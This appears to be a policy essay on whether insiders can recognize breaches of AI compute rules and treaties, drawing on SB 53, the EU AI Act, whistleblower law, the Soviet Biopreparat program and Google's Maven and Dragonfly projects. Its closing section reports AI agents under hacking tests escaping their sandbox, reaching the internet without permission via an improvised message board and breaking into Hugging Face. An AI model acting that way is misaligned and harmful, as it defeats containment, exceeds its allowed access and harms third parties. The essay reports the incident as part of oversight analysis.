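These state thresholds may not last. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. One of its bills, the FRONTIER Act, would set duties according to what a system can do. An insider would then need to see test results, and knowing the number of chips would help her much less.

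### One technician and one run

Suppose a data center technician knows that one training run used 8,000 H100 chips for 32 days. She can look up the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers and find the formula for total FLOP in the Commission's guidelines.

Most the chips could do: 8,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 2,764,800 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40 percent of top speed: about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP

She can immediately rule out the American threshold, SB 53's 10^26 FLOP, unless the model had a lot of other training. Even at full speed, the run would use less than a quarter of that, or less than half with 8-bit numbers.

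The European question is harder because she doesn't know how efficiently the chips worked. With 16-bit numbers, the run crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the chips averaged more than about 46 percent of top speed. Suppose the training team, which has that figure, tells her it was 40 percent, so the run alone stayed under the threshold. Meanwhile, another team used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text and discarded nine-tenths of it. The true total is about 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If she knew about the text but counted only the tenth that the company kept, she would get about 8.9 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that no notice was due.

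A much larger run would be easier to classify. If 20,000 of the same chips ran for 40 days, they would cross the European threshold at only 15 percent of top speed, and the technician could be nearly certain of this from public documents and her two facts. Staff can classify huge runs without help, but a company trying to avoid the rule would presumably keep its runs just below the threshold, where staff can't classify them on their own.

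The table lists what she would need to go from her chip count to a breach.

| Fact | Who has it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of the chip | Published by the manufacturer | The most the run could have used |
| Efficiency and number format | Training team | The run's actual FLOP |
| Other training of the same model | Whoever keeps the model's records | The cumulative total |
| Computation for private synthetic data | Data team | The European total |
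| Plans to offer the model in the EU | Product team | Whether the European rules apply |
| Last year's revenue | Finance team, or published accounts | Whether most of SB 53's duties apply |
| The notice to the Commission | Legal team and the Commission | Whether the company broke the European notice rule |
| The safety framework | Company website | Whether the company broke SB 53's publication rule |

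She can look up the first and last rows herself, and perhaps the revenue. The rest belongs to at least four different teams.

### What counts as a reasonable belief

Whistleblower laws generally don't require a person to be right. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows certain kinds of wrongdoing, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the law for federal employees covers someone who "reasonably believes" there is a danger, while the federal railroad safety law covers someone who reports a danger "in good faith". Good faith mostly requires honesty, while reasonableness also depends on whether the evidence would persuade someone else.

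*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good practice, defines a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in equivalent circumstances. This comparison matters a great deal to someone who has seen only one part of a breach. Under this definition, a court would compare the technician with other technicians. She might keep her protection after overlooking the rule that evaluations don't count, but a senior training engineer who made the same mistake might not.

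The technician's two facts probably wouldn't be enough by themselves. If they show that the run was far over 10^25 FLOP, she has good reason to believe that a notice was due, but no reason to believe that it is missing. Nobody would normally tell a technician about a notice, so it means little that she hasn't heard of one. If a colleague in the legal team mentioned that the company had decided not to send one, she could reasonably believe that it was missing, even if the colleague turned out to be mistaken.

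Under SB 53, she might recognize a violation on her own. If she saw a run clearly over 10^26 FLOP inside a company with billions in revenue, and the company's public website had no safety framework, those two facts together would point to a violation.

### Who is covered

SB 53 itself protects only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The technician doesn't manage such risks, so she isn't covered, and her chip count wouldn't show a danger of that size anyway.

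An older California law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, fills much of the gap. It protects employees in general when they report a violation of a state, federal or local law to the government or within their company. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. METR notes that it covers reports that a company has broken SB 53. The technician could use it if she is an employee in California, but her position is less clear if she works for a contractor, as many people in data centers do.

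An employee may also worry about revealing trade secrets, since a company could well treat its chip count as one. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law". Because the violation need only be suspected, an employee with one piece of evidence can show it to a lawyer before she is sure that anyone broke the law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

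Illinois's SB 315 may be more forgiving to whistleblowers. It amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect people who in good faith disclose a violation of SB 315, and METR notes that the provision doesn't limit whom they may tell.

Like MIRI's draft, all of these laws protect disclosures, but it is much less clear that they would protect the technician if her manager punished her for asking the training team about efficiency or the data team about synthetic text.

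### A European rule and an American employee

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. According to METR, it gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law when they report on general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has an online reporting tool. Ganz and Koch note that the directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

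But most of the people who build frontier models work in California, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her employer crossed 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission. She can use the AI Office's tool, but she appears to lack legal protection if she does. The directive doesn't cover her American contract. Section 1102.5 protects reports about state, federal and local law, and the AI Act is none of these. SB 53 would protect her only if the same conduct broke SB 53 or created a catastrophic danger, and only if managing such risks is part of her job.

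The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, may give her a weaker protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, committing not to retaliate against staff who report information about systemic risk to the authorities. Meta hasn't signed. It is uncertain whether a missing notice counts as information about systemic risk.

An AI treaty could leave the same gap. If the treaty prohibited a training run but no domestic law did, section 1102.5 might not cover a Californian who reported the run, because she would be reporting a breach of an agreement between countries. To close the gap, each country would have to write the treaty's limits into its own law, or protect reports about the treaty directly, as MIRI's draft would require.

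Unlike any single employee, the AI Office knows which notices it has received. The technician can't tell whether her 20,000 chips and 40 days amount to a breach, but the Office could check in a few minutes. Her report might therefore be very useful even though she can't yet say she believes anyone broke the law. Protection that depends on such a belief works badly here because it is strongest for people who have already connected the facts. The Office could connect them itself if more people reported the individual facts they knew.

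### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI company staff across the United States from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law involving AI, a serious danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology. It would also cover independent contractors and former employees, so a contract technician would have more protection than she has in California.

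Grassley tried in late September to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

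Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find two problems that would matter to someone with partial knowledge. First, the only legal violations the bill covers are federal, so reporting a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act wouldn't qualify unless the breach also involved a serious danger or broke a federal rule. Second, an employee who reports a danger would have to show both that it exists and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. They argue that no comparable law imposes this double burden and that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defense.

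The second problem is worse for someone at the edge of a project than at its center. A safety researcher may know what the executives did about her warning, but the technician would have to learn about meetings she wasn't invited to. If the phrase were removed, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, she would have to show only the danger.

### What companies must tell their staff

SB 53 requires frontier developers to give covered employees clear notice of their whistleblower rights. Illinois will require a workplace poster or an annual written notice, and signatories of the European code commit to informing their workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Employees can learn from these notices where to report a suspicion, but not that the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if the data is discarded.

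The European code comes closer to helping staff recognize a breach because it deals with the company's own safety rules. But METR reports that the code only encourages signatories to communicate their safety framework clearly to staff. A company can therefore comply while most of its engineers have never read the framework. Because a posted notice doesn't show that staff know what it says, someone would have to ask a broad sample of them, including contractors and the people who run the clusters, whether they could name the threshold and the office that takes reports. A survey limited to safety researchers would probably overstate awareness.

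## The Soviet biological weapons program and what its workers were told

The Soviet biological weapons program broke an arms treaty for nearly twenty years. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what looked like an ordinary drug and pesticide business. Many of its scientists knew they were making weapons, but they had no office that would take a report, whereas an American or European employee who recognizes a breach can usually find one.

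### A ban that depends on purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, making, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins for use as weapons, but allows defensive research, for example on vaccines. Bacteria grow in the same broths and vats whether the product is a vaccine, a pesticide or a weapon, so a technician could see every step of a process and still not know whether it was lawful. The Convention has no inspection system that could settle the question.

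The Soviet Union ratified the Convention in February 1975 and claimed to have no biological weapons, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland. But it had worked on them since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates a second phase to about 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to expand the program by using genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war. They signed the Convention at about the same time.

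The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1973 after a secret decree by its leader, Leonid Brezhnev. It was officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency, but its real job was to develop biological weapons. The civilian cover let its scientists attend conferences abroad and order disease strains from foreign collections, which a military laboratory couldn't have done. Ken Alibek, the agency's deputy head from 1988, writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), that it had about 30,000 staff in the late 1980s, out of more than 60,000 in the whole program, and that total spending in 1990 was close to a billion dollars. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover.

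Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the program in 1992.

### Documents and memories

There is little doubt that the Soviet program violated the Convention or that officials lied about it. Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992, though Zilinskas notes that Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling the program defensive. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that internal papers from the last years of the Cold War show Soviet leaders debating how to cover up the program.

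Evidence about what the staff heard and believed is weaker because nearly all of it is recollection. According to Zilinskas, the program's own records remain secret, and the military officers who ran it have spoken about it only to deny it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked at Biopreparat. According to CISSM, Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg's 2012 history of the program relies heavily on interviews with them, along with Communist Party papers and declassified British and American documents.

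Alibek gives the fullest account of what recruits learned, but he published it more than twenty years after his recruitment, and he reconstructs whole conversations. Some American experts also doubted his warnings about what Russia might still be building. Peter Jahrling, an army scientist who attended some of his debriefings, called his idea of a combined smallpox and Ebola weapon "sheer fantasy". Alibek is probably more reliable about his early years, since his account of them is unflattering to him.

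The biologist Igor Domaradskij, who helped set up the program's genetic research, privately printed his memoir in Moscow in 1995. Alibek quotes from it, though the two men weren't friends and Domaradskij had criticized Alibek's doctoral thesis.

### From the factory floor to the Kremlin

In 1975 Alibek, a newly qualified army doctor, arrived for training at Omutninsk, a remote site that officially made pesticides and did in fact make them. Schoolchildren played in part of the compound, and the guards at the gate wore no uniforms. The workers who ran the big vats thought the recruits were pampered graduates and made them scrub floors. Alibek and Handelman write that these workers did not know the real purpose of the training. The workers were growing a harmless bacterium, and the recruits beside them were practicing the same steps so that they could later grow dangerous ones.

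These workers are a good example of insiders who lacked the facts they needed to recognize a breach. They could have known every term of the Convention and still not noticed it, because their own part of the work was legal.

A later building at Omutninsk separated staff physically. Its outer zone held offices and laboratories for harmless organisms, while the dangerous work took place in two sealed inner zones. Alibek says someone could spend a whole day in the outer zone without realizing what was happening in the inner ones. At headquarters in Moscow, secretaries had to leave the room before anyone discussed secrets, and messages used codes such as L4 for anthrax and N1 for smallpox. But Alibek says the secretaries' ignorance was a fiction, and he assumed his driver had worked a few things out from overheard conversations.

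Scientists heard a different story than factory workers did. The colonel who recruited Alibek told him the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek suspected this wasn't the whole truth, but he was 25 and too flattered to care. At Omutninsk, officers from the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the recruits forms that described their work as secret defensive research. The recruits also signed a pledge never to reveal what they did. Alibek writes that by then they had little doubt about what the place was for.

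Directors knew what their institutes were developing, but they didn't necessarily know what the government had decided. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance for top-level decisions. Alibek recalls that in 1990 he drafted a decree to end the agency's offensive work, and his boss, Yury Kalinin, sent it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. It came back approved, but with an added paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for production. Alibek relied on the first part and had a test chamber destroyed, while a colleague went on approving railcars for mobile weapons production. The institute directors knew that the decree existed, but headquarters never sent it to them.

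Unlike the scientists, Soviet diplomats knew the treaty and handled the official replies to American complaints, but nobody had officially told them about the program. Alibek believed that only four senior leaders were fully informed, and the foreign minister wasn't one of them. Several diplomats guessed anyway, and one department chief told Biopreparat's representatives to stop lying to him.

Information crossed the divisions in other places too. Alibek found that he could learn more on a smoking break than from a month of memos. Zilinskas and Leitenberg could describe some of the military planning only because military scientists had told Biopreparat colleagues about it, at work or while relaxing.

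Having to memorize the cover story may have alerted some of the staff to the weapons program. By 1988, as Western inspections became more likely, Biopreparat had a manual of questions that inspectors might ask, with answers for employees to memorize. Workers at a real pesticide plant wouldn't need to memorize what each room was for, so the manual gave anyone who still believed the cover story a reason to doubt it. The memoir doesn't describe how the workers reacted.

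### What the staff knew about the treaty

At least some staff knew about the Convention, because the KGB told them. In a five-minute private interview during his training, an officer told Alibek that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty on biological warfare and that nobody was allowed to make such weapons. The officer added that the United States had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed this as well. The other recruits, ten or fifteen in all, also had individual sessions, so they probably heard something similar.

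This was a fair summary of the ban, and Alibek heard it in the same year that his government ratified the Convention and claimed to have no such weapons. The officer did not mention that claim and, more importantly, gave Alibek an excuse for breaking the rule along with the rule itself.

Some senior scientists knew the Convention's terms well enough to look for a way around them. In the 1970s a group of leading biologists asked the Communist Party to fund a weapon based on peptides, small molecules that regulate processes in the body. According to Alibek, they argued that the Convention didn't cover weapons made from substances the human body produces. It was a poor argument, since the treaty's full name is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and they were proposing a toxin.

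It is less clear whether Domaradskij thought he was breaking the treaty. He joined the program after a meeting at the Kremlin in 1972, where an official offered him research on antibiotic-resistant plague and tularemia, a debilitating infection that people catch from animals. Alibek says Domaradskij understood the purpose of the work. In the passages that Alibek quotes, Domaradskij recalls that he saw the problems as strictly scientific at first and had moral doubts later. He also writes that few people who turned down the government's offers got a chance to work. None of these passages mentions the treaty.

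The staff seem to have used the word "defense" loosely. The young scientists at Omutninsk argued over drinks about whether doctors should turn diseases into weapons, so they evidently didn't think they were making vaccines. But a person can know he is making a weapon and still consider it defensive if he thinks the enemy has one. Alibek and his colleagues compared Biopreparat to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb.

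They were wrong about the American program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports, from Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, that American intelligence may have helped create the mistake by spreading false stories about continued secret work, and that the Soviet Union may have expanded its anthrax program in response. Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials must have known the truth, because their spies had found no real evidence of an American program. This was an inference, though, and the historians' account suggests that at least some leaders were fooled too.

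### Two defectors and what they added

Western governments had suspected a breach for years. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological plant, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. Some American scientists weren't convinced. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the biologist Matthew Meselson grew more doubtful after an American professor who had been living in the city reported seeing nothing unusual. Other scientists noted that even a real leak could have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows. Outsiders knew that people had caught anthrax, but they couldn't establish the purpose of the plant's work or the size of the program behind it.

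Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's top scientists, ran an institute in Leningrad that developed ways to dry and mill germs into fine powder. In October 1989 he went to Paris on a business trip that Alibek had approved, and defected from there to Britain. Alibek thought at the time that there was a lot Pasechnik didn't know, because he had never worked in weapons production. But Pasechnik knew what Biopreparat was really for, which no outsider could have learned from its name or buildings.

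Alibek left for the United States in October 1992, some months after resigning. As the agency's second in command, he had helped run it from headquarters and organized the effort to deceive inspectors. He says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. Issues in Science and Technology likewise reports that the program's full magnitude came out only with the defections of 1989 and 1992.

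According to Alibek, no scientist or technician had defected from Biopreparat in the fifteen years before Pasechnik. If the agency employed only 10,000 people on average, that is 150,000 working years without a defection. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement on superintelligence, expect that even a compartmentalized state project would involve many people, any of whom might talk. Biopreparat is a serious counterexample. Planners can't estimate the chance of a leak by multiplying a small chance of talking by the number of staff, because the same fear and beliefs may keep all of them quiet.

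Pasechnik's disclosure didn't stop the program either. Britain and the United States protested in private and kept his defection secret. A former American official later told Alibek that the two governments had feared a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and delay other arms control. According to Alibek, Biopreparat kept developing weapons for another two years.

The protests led to a visit by British and American experts in January 1991. At one institute, they asked to see the building with the chamber where staff set off small explosions to test how germ weapons spread. The guide said he had lost the key to one room, and then that the light bulb had burned out. When a visitor took out a flashlight, the guide tried to grab it. The light showed dents and pits in the walls, which the guide blamed on careless builders' hammers. The leader of the British group told Alibek over dinner that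 he didn't believe any of it. Biopreparat still counted the visit as a success because the experts could prove nothing.

### Would a guide to the treaty have helped?

If every Biopreparat employee had received a clear guide to the Convention in 1980, the workers at the pesticide vats would have learned a rule that their own work didn't break. They would have needed a list of suspicious signs instead, and even that would have been hard to write for a country with a lawful defensive program. Alibek, for example, was vaccinated repeatedly against plague, anthrax and tularemia, which would be odd for someone making pesticides but normal for someone working on biological defense.

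Most of the scientists would have learned little new about their own work from the guide. It could have corrected the KGB officer on one point, since the Convention doesn't let a state build these weapons in secret, even if it thinks a rival is doing so. This might have troubled a few people who were already uneasy. One of Alibek's fellow recruits, also a doctor, asked him how doctors could do such work. Alibek asked himself the same question but stayed for another sixteen years.

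Alibek had tried to get out after about four months. He took a train to a city five hours away, hoping to avoid the KGB's censors, and posted a letter asking his father to have him reassigned. The defense minister refused. Alibek then began to feel proud that he was so important and gave up on leaving, and nobody else in his group left either.

Even an employee who was convinced that the program broke the Convention had nobody safe to tell. The Convention had no inspectors to write to, the KGB watched the staff, and the diplomats who dealt with foreign complaints had no power over the program. After Pasechnik defected, an official at a meeting proposed killing him. A KGB colonel ended the discussion, though Alibek took this to mean that the KGB didn't need advice from amateurs.

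A guide might have done more good around 1990, when people were less afraid. By then Alibek could argue openly for ending the weapons work, and although he made enemies, he kept his job. But he lacked good evidence about the Americans until December 1991, when he visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation. In Arkansas, he found a dusty notebook from 1973 in a building that had once treated waste from weapons production. One laboratory in Maryland had two anthrax specialists, compared with the two thousand he says the Soviet program had. He concluded that the United States had given up biological weapons.

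His military companions on the trip weren't persuaded, and one of them stopped the bus to climb a water tower and look for secrets. Kalinin then added a summary to the delegation's report, claiming the visit had proved that the United States had a weapons program. Alibek resigned over this, though he had other reasons, including years of quarrels with Kalinin and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

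Alibek's story suggests that some insiders would need proof of the other side's compliance even more than they would need to know the treaty's terms. If the verifier of an AI treaty let staff from each country visit the other's data centers, the visits might remove the excuse that the KGB officer gave Alibek.

### How far this applies to AI companies

AI chips, like fermenters, have both lawful and forbidden uses. Generous funding, hard problems and a sense of national importance attracted the Soviet biologists, and some of these may attract AI researchers too. If two rival countries signed an AI treaty, a manager in either one could easily tell new staff that the other side was cheating.

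But a Soviet scientist who had tested a plague aerosol on monkeys knew from his own work what it was for, while an engineer with one of six training jobs might need to know about the others to recognize a breach. Biopreparat is therefore better evidence about why people keep quiet after recognizing a breach than about why they fail to recognize one.

Verifiers of an AI treaty would probably depend less on insiders to find sites than verifiers of a bioweapons treaty, because a large AI cluster is much harder to hide than a fermenter. Alibek calculated that a single twenty-ton fermenter could produce, in a day or two, enough anthrax to arm a missile, and a fermenter fits inside an ordinary factory.

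An engineer's options also depend on where she works. In California, she can resign, hire a lawyer or call a journalist, and she has some legal protection if she goes to the authorities. Secrecy at companies like hers rests mostly on contracts and restricted access, and employees have sometimes broken it, as they did at Google. An engineer on a secret military project in a closed country would be much closer to Alibek's position in 1975. She might know the treaty, believe that the other side had already broken it, and have no way to report what she had seen except by leaving the country.

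## Google's Maven and Dragonfly projects, and secrecy in AI companies now

Most of Biopreparat's scientists knew what they were making, but in 2017 some of the people who prepared data for Maven, a Pentagon project at Google, didn't know that Google had ordered the work or that the Pentagon would use it. In 2018, most of Google's staff learned from the news that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Neither project broke a treaty, and employees protested mainly on ethical grounds. But accounts from former staff and leaked documents show, step by step, how people who knew only part of a project became suspicious.

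### The people who labeled images for Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department program to analyze drone video with machine learning. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*, the Pentagon wanted software that could detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and follow individuals as they came and went.

Such software learns from images in which people have already marked the buildings, trees and vehicles. In October 2017, Google sent satellite images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which divides work like this into tiny tasks for people online. The Intercept (2019), an investigative news site, reported this based on leaked emails. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military, and said that most customers stay anonymous.

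A former worker told the site that people usually get a reason for a task, such as that drawing boxes around a product will help machines recognize it. If the Maven workers got a similar explanation, it was true but didn't help them work out what the project was for. Figure Eight also supplied image labels for driverless cars, so the task was a poor clue to its purpose. The workers needed to know who Google's customer was, and even Google's name might have misled them, since Google makes maps.

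They also had little chance to compare their work, since each did separate tasks on a website and Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States. Even after Google's role became public in 2018, a worker would have had to connect the news with boxes drawn months earlier to recognize their own part. In September 2018, Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among them, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The Intercept spoke to several Figure Eight workers and mentions none who had recognized Maven in their own work. Someone who labeled data for an undeclared training run would probably have the same difficulty recognizing it, however well they knew the treaty.

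### How word of Maven spread inside Google

Google's engineers had the advantage of working with one another. Laura Nolan led a team that ran part of the company's cloud infrastructure. She began her account of how she became aware of Maven with a one-to-one meeting in late 2017 with another technical lead, whom she always tried to see when she was in San Francisco (Internet Health Report, 2022). An account on the AI Now Institute's website says that another engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post and that concern then spread. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill.

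In early 2018, engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that cuts a computer system off from outside networks. They objected because it would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). A bank might want the same feature, so its design didn't reveal a military purpose. One source said that Google's top technical executive then postponed the feature. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees quoted in Gulf Times described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests.

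Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against military work and about a dozen resigned. Google let the Maven contract expire.

Google said the Maven contract was only a test on unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Even if this was all true, the engineers could have been right to worry, because an analyst who reviewed a flagged vehicle might report it to someone who chose targets. An engineer could understand all of the software without knowing what the Air Force would do with its output.

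Employees who knew about Maven also had trouble learning its size. Executives told them the contract was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. The two figures may describe different stages, though The Intercept says executives misled the staff. Whether a project breached an AI treaty could depend on its size, so staff would need to know more than that it existed.

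### The few hundred who knew about Dragonfly

A handful of Google executives began discussing a censored search engine for China in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. The search app, code-named Dragonfly, would blacklist terms such as "human rights" and "student protest" and link each person's searches to their phone number, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Google had told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about the project, or around 0.35 percent, The Intercept (2018) reported.

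Unlike the image labelers, the people working on Dragonfly knew what they were building, and the secrecy mostly kept them from discussing it. Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of Dragonfly's privacy review, was the first participant to speak publicly. He said managers kept the project's teams apart and discouraged them from communicating, even about technical problems, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China. Leaders avoided taking notes in high-level meetings. Some staff heard they would lose their jobs if they talked about Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project.

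The staff also couldn't check whether Google's founders approved. According to three sources, Beaumont told staff that co-founder Sergey Brin had met senior Chinese officials and wanted Google to return to China. But the teams weren't allowed to raise the subject with Brin. In August 2018, Brin told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly, though he may have known more than he admitted. Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them. Beaumont didn't respond to requests for comment. In a company subject to an AI treaty, a manager could similarly assure engineers that the verifier had approved a training run, and forbid them to ask the verifier about it.

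Google kept Dragonfly secret for a little over 18 months, until The Intercept published details in August 2018. If 300 people knew throughout, that is about 450 person-years before the leak, compared with about 150,000 at Biopreparat without a defection. The comparison is very rough and leaves out any corporate secrets that never leaked. But Google could only threaten to fire people, a much weaker deterrent than the KGB's threats.

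### How everyone else found out

As many as 1,400 employees signed a protest letter that August. They wrote that most of them had learned of Dragonfly from news reports and that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions about our work". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* reproduces the full text.

Even people who had never worked on the project could reasonably make this complaint. An executive later told the Dragonfly teams that some of them had been improving Google's handling of Chinese, which "also benefit[s] users globally". An engineer elsewhere in the company could have done similar work for ordinary reasons, with no way of knowing whether a censored search engine would use it.

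After Maven, Google had published AI principles that ruled out technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of human rights. The signatories argued that these weren't enough if managers could start a project like Dragonfly in secret. They asked for independent ombudspeople, ethics reviews that included ordinary staff, enough openness for each person to choose what to work on, and published assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap feature. Two organizers wrote in an email, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine For China*, that relying on individual employees to organize against each bad project "assumes employees know about a project to begin with".

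Companies often keep new products secret before launch, and Google at first refused to comment on "speculation about future plans". In October, chief executive Sundar Pichai called Dragonfly an "experiment" and said it was unclear whether the company would or could launch it. But people on the project said their managers had told them to have it ready between January and April 2019, or sooner, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment. Most of this evidence comes from one news outlet and from employees who didn't give their names, though three of them independently supported Zunger's account of Beaumont.

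News reports were enough for Google's privacy staff to recognize that Dragonfly had broken a company rule, under which they are supposed to review any analysis of people's search queries. The Dragonfly engineers had been taking queries from 265.com, a Google-owned Chinese web directory that sent its visitors' searches to Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They looked up which websites Google would show for those queries, tested which of them China's censors blocked, and compiled a blacklist of thousands of sites.

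The privacy staff knew the rule and knew that nobody had asked them to review anything from 265.com. The only fact they lacked was that engineers were using the data, which they learned from a news article in August. They confronted the executives in charge, who barred the engineers from using the data. According to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the ban stopped progress on the project, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. The compliance officer in the earlier example of six training jobs is in much the same position, lacking only the cluster's log.

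### Counting code changes

In December 2018, Google told the Dragonfly teams that it had no current plans to launch, but Pichai wouldn't rule out launching later. Some employees outside the project didn't trust this and started their own investigation, which The Intercept (2019) described the following March. They watched the stored code of two apps that Google had planned to release in China, looked up how many people the company still assigned to Dragonfly's budget, and shared their findings on an internal mailing list.

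The group counted about 500 changes to Dragonfly's code in December and more than 400 in January and February. About 100 people were still in the project's "cost center", the budget unit that paid for them. The group concluded that development was continuing.

Their figures don't show whether Dragonfly was continuing. One source said that the number of changes had ranged from about 150 to 500 a month since August 2017. If the 400 covers both January and February, the rate had dropped to a little over 200 a month, near the bottom of that range. Managers had also told staff to finish what they were doing before moving to other teams, so some changes would have continued even if the project was ending. The cost center is also weak evidence, because an executive had written in December that the company had only started to match budgets to people's actual work. One person familiar with Dragonfly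 thought it was over.

The group might have learned more by reading the changes than by counting them, since a new feature is better evidence of development than a corrected error. Still, they found two independent signs without management's help, and only because Google let uninvolved employees see the code and the budget. Google later conducted its own review of Dragonfly in secret. Two sources told The Intercept (2019) that wider access to some of the project's documents would probably have caused more controversy.

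### Restricted access since 2025

An OpenAI employee might find it harder to do what the Google group did. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced "information tenting", under which employees can access only the projects they have clearance for. For example, according to The Decoder, people working on o1, a model code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting separates even senior staff from one another, and that it has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

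The Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025) notes. An OpenAI spokesperson described the changes as part of its investment in privacy and security, and the company said no single incident had prompted them, according to Design & Reuse. These reports don't show how strictly OpenAI applies the rules in late 2026, or whether its competitors have similar ones.

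OpenAI has good reasons to restrict access. A spy with access to only one project learns less, and a verifier would presumably also want companies to protect dangerous models from theft. But the same restriction would stop an uncleared engineer from counting another team's training jobs. If an AI treaty required strict security, staff would probably be less able to recognize a breach, so the treaty would need to give them another way to compare what they know.

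In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified AI work for the Pentagon, partly because they wouldn't be able to know how the military used their technology, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon AI deals* (2026). The signatories argued that even Google can't monitor its AI on classified networks that have no outside connection, The Next Web reported. Eight years earlier, the Group of Nine had refused to build a feature to isolate systems this way.

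In February 2025, Google also removed its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms (Fortune, 2026). An employee who discovered a project like Maven today could no longer cite that pledge.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Staff can also miss something that nobody is hiding. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this and realized what had happened only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

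OpenAI's incident report lists several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of the server that hosted the board. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered.

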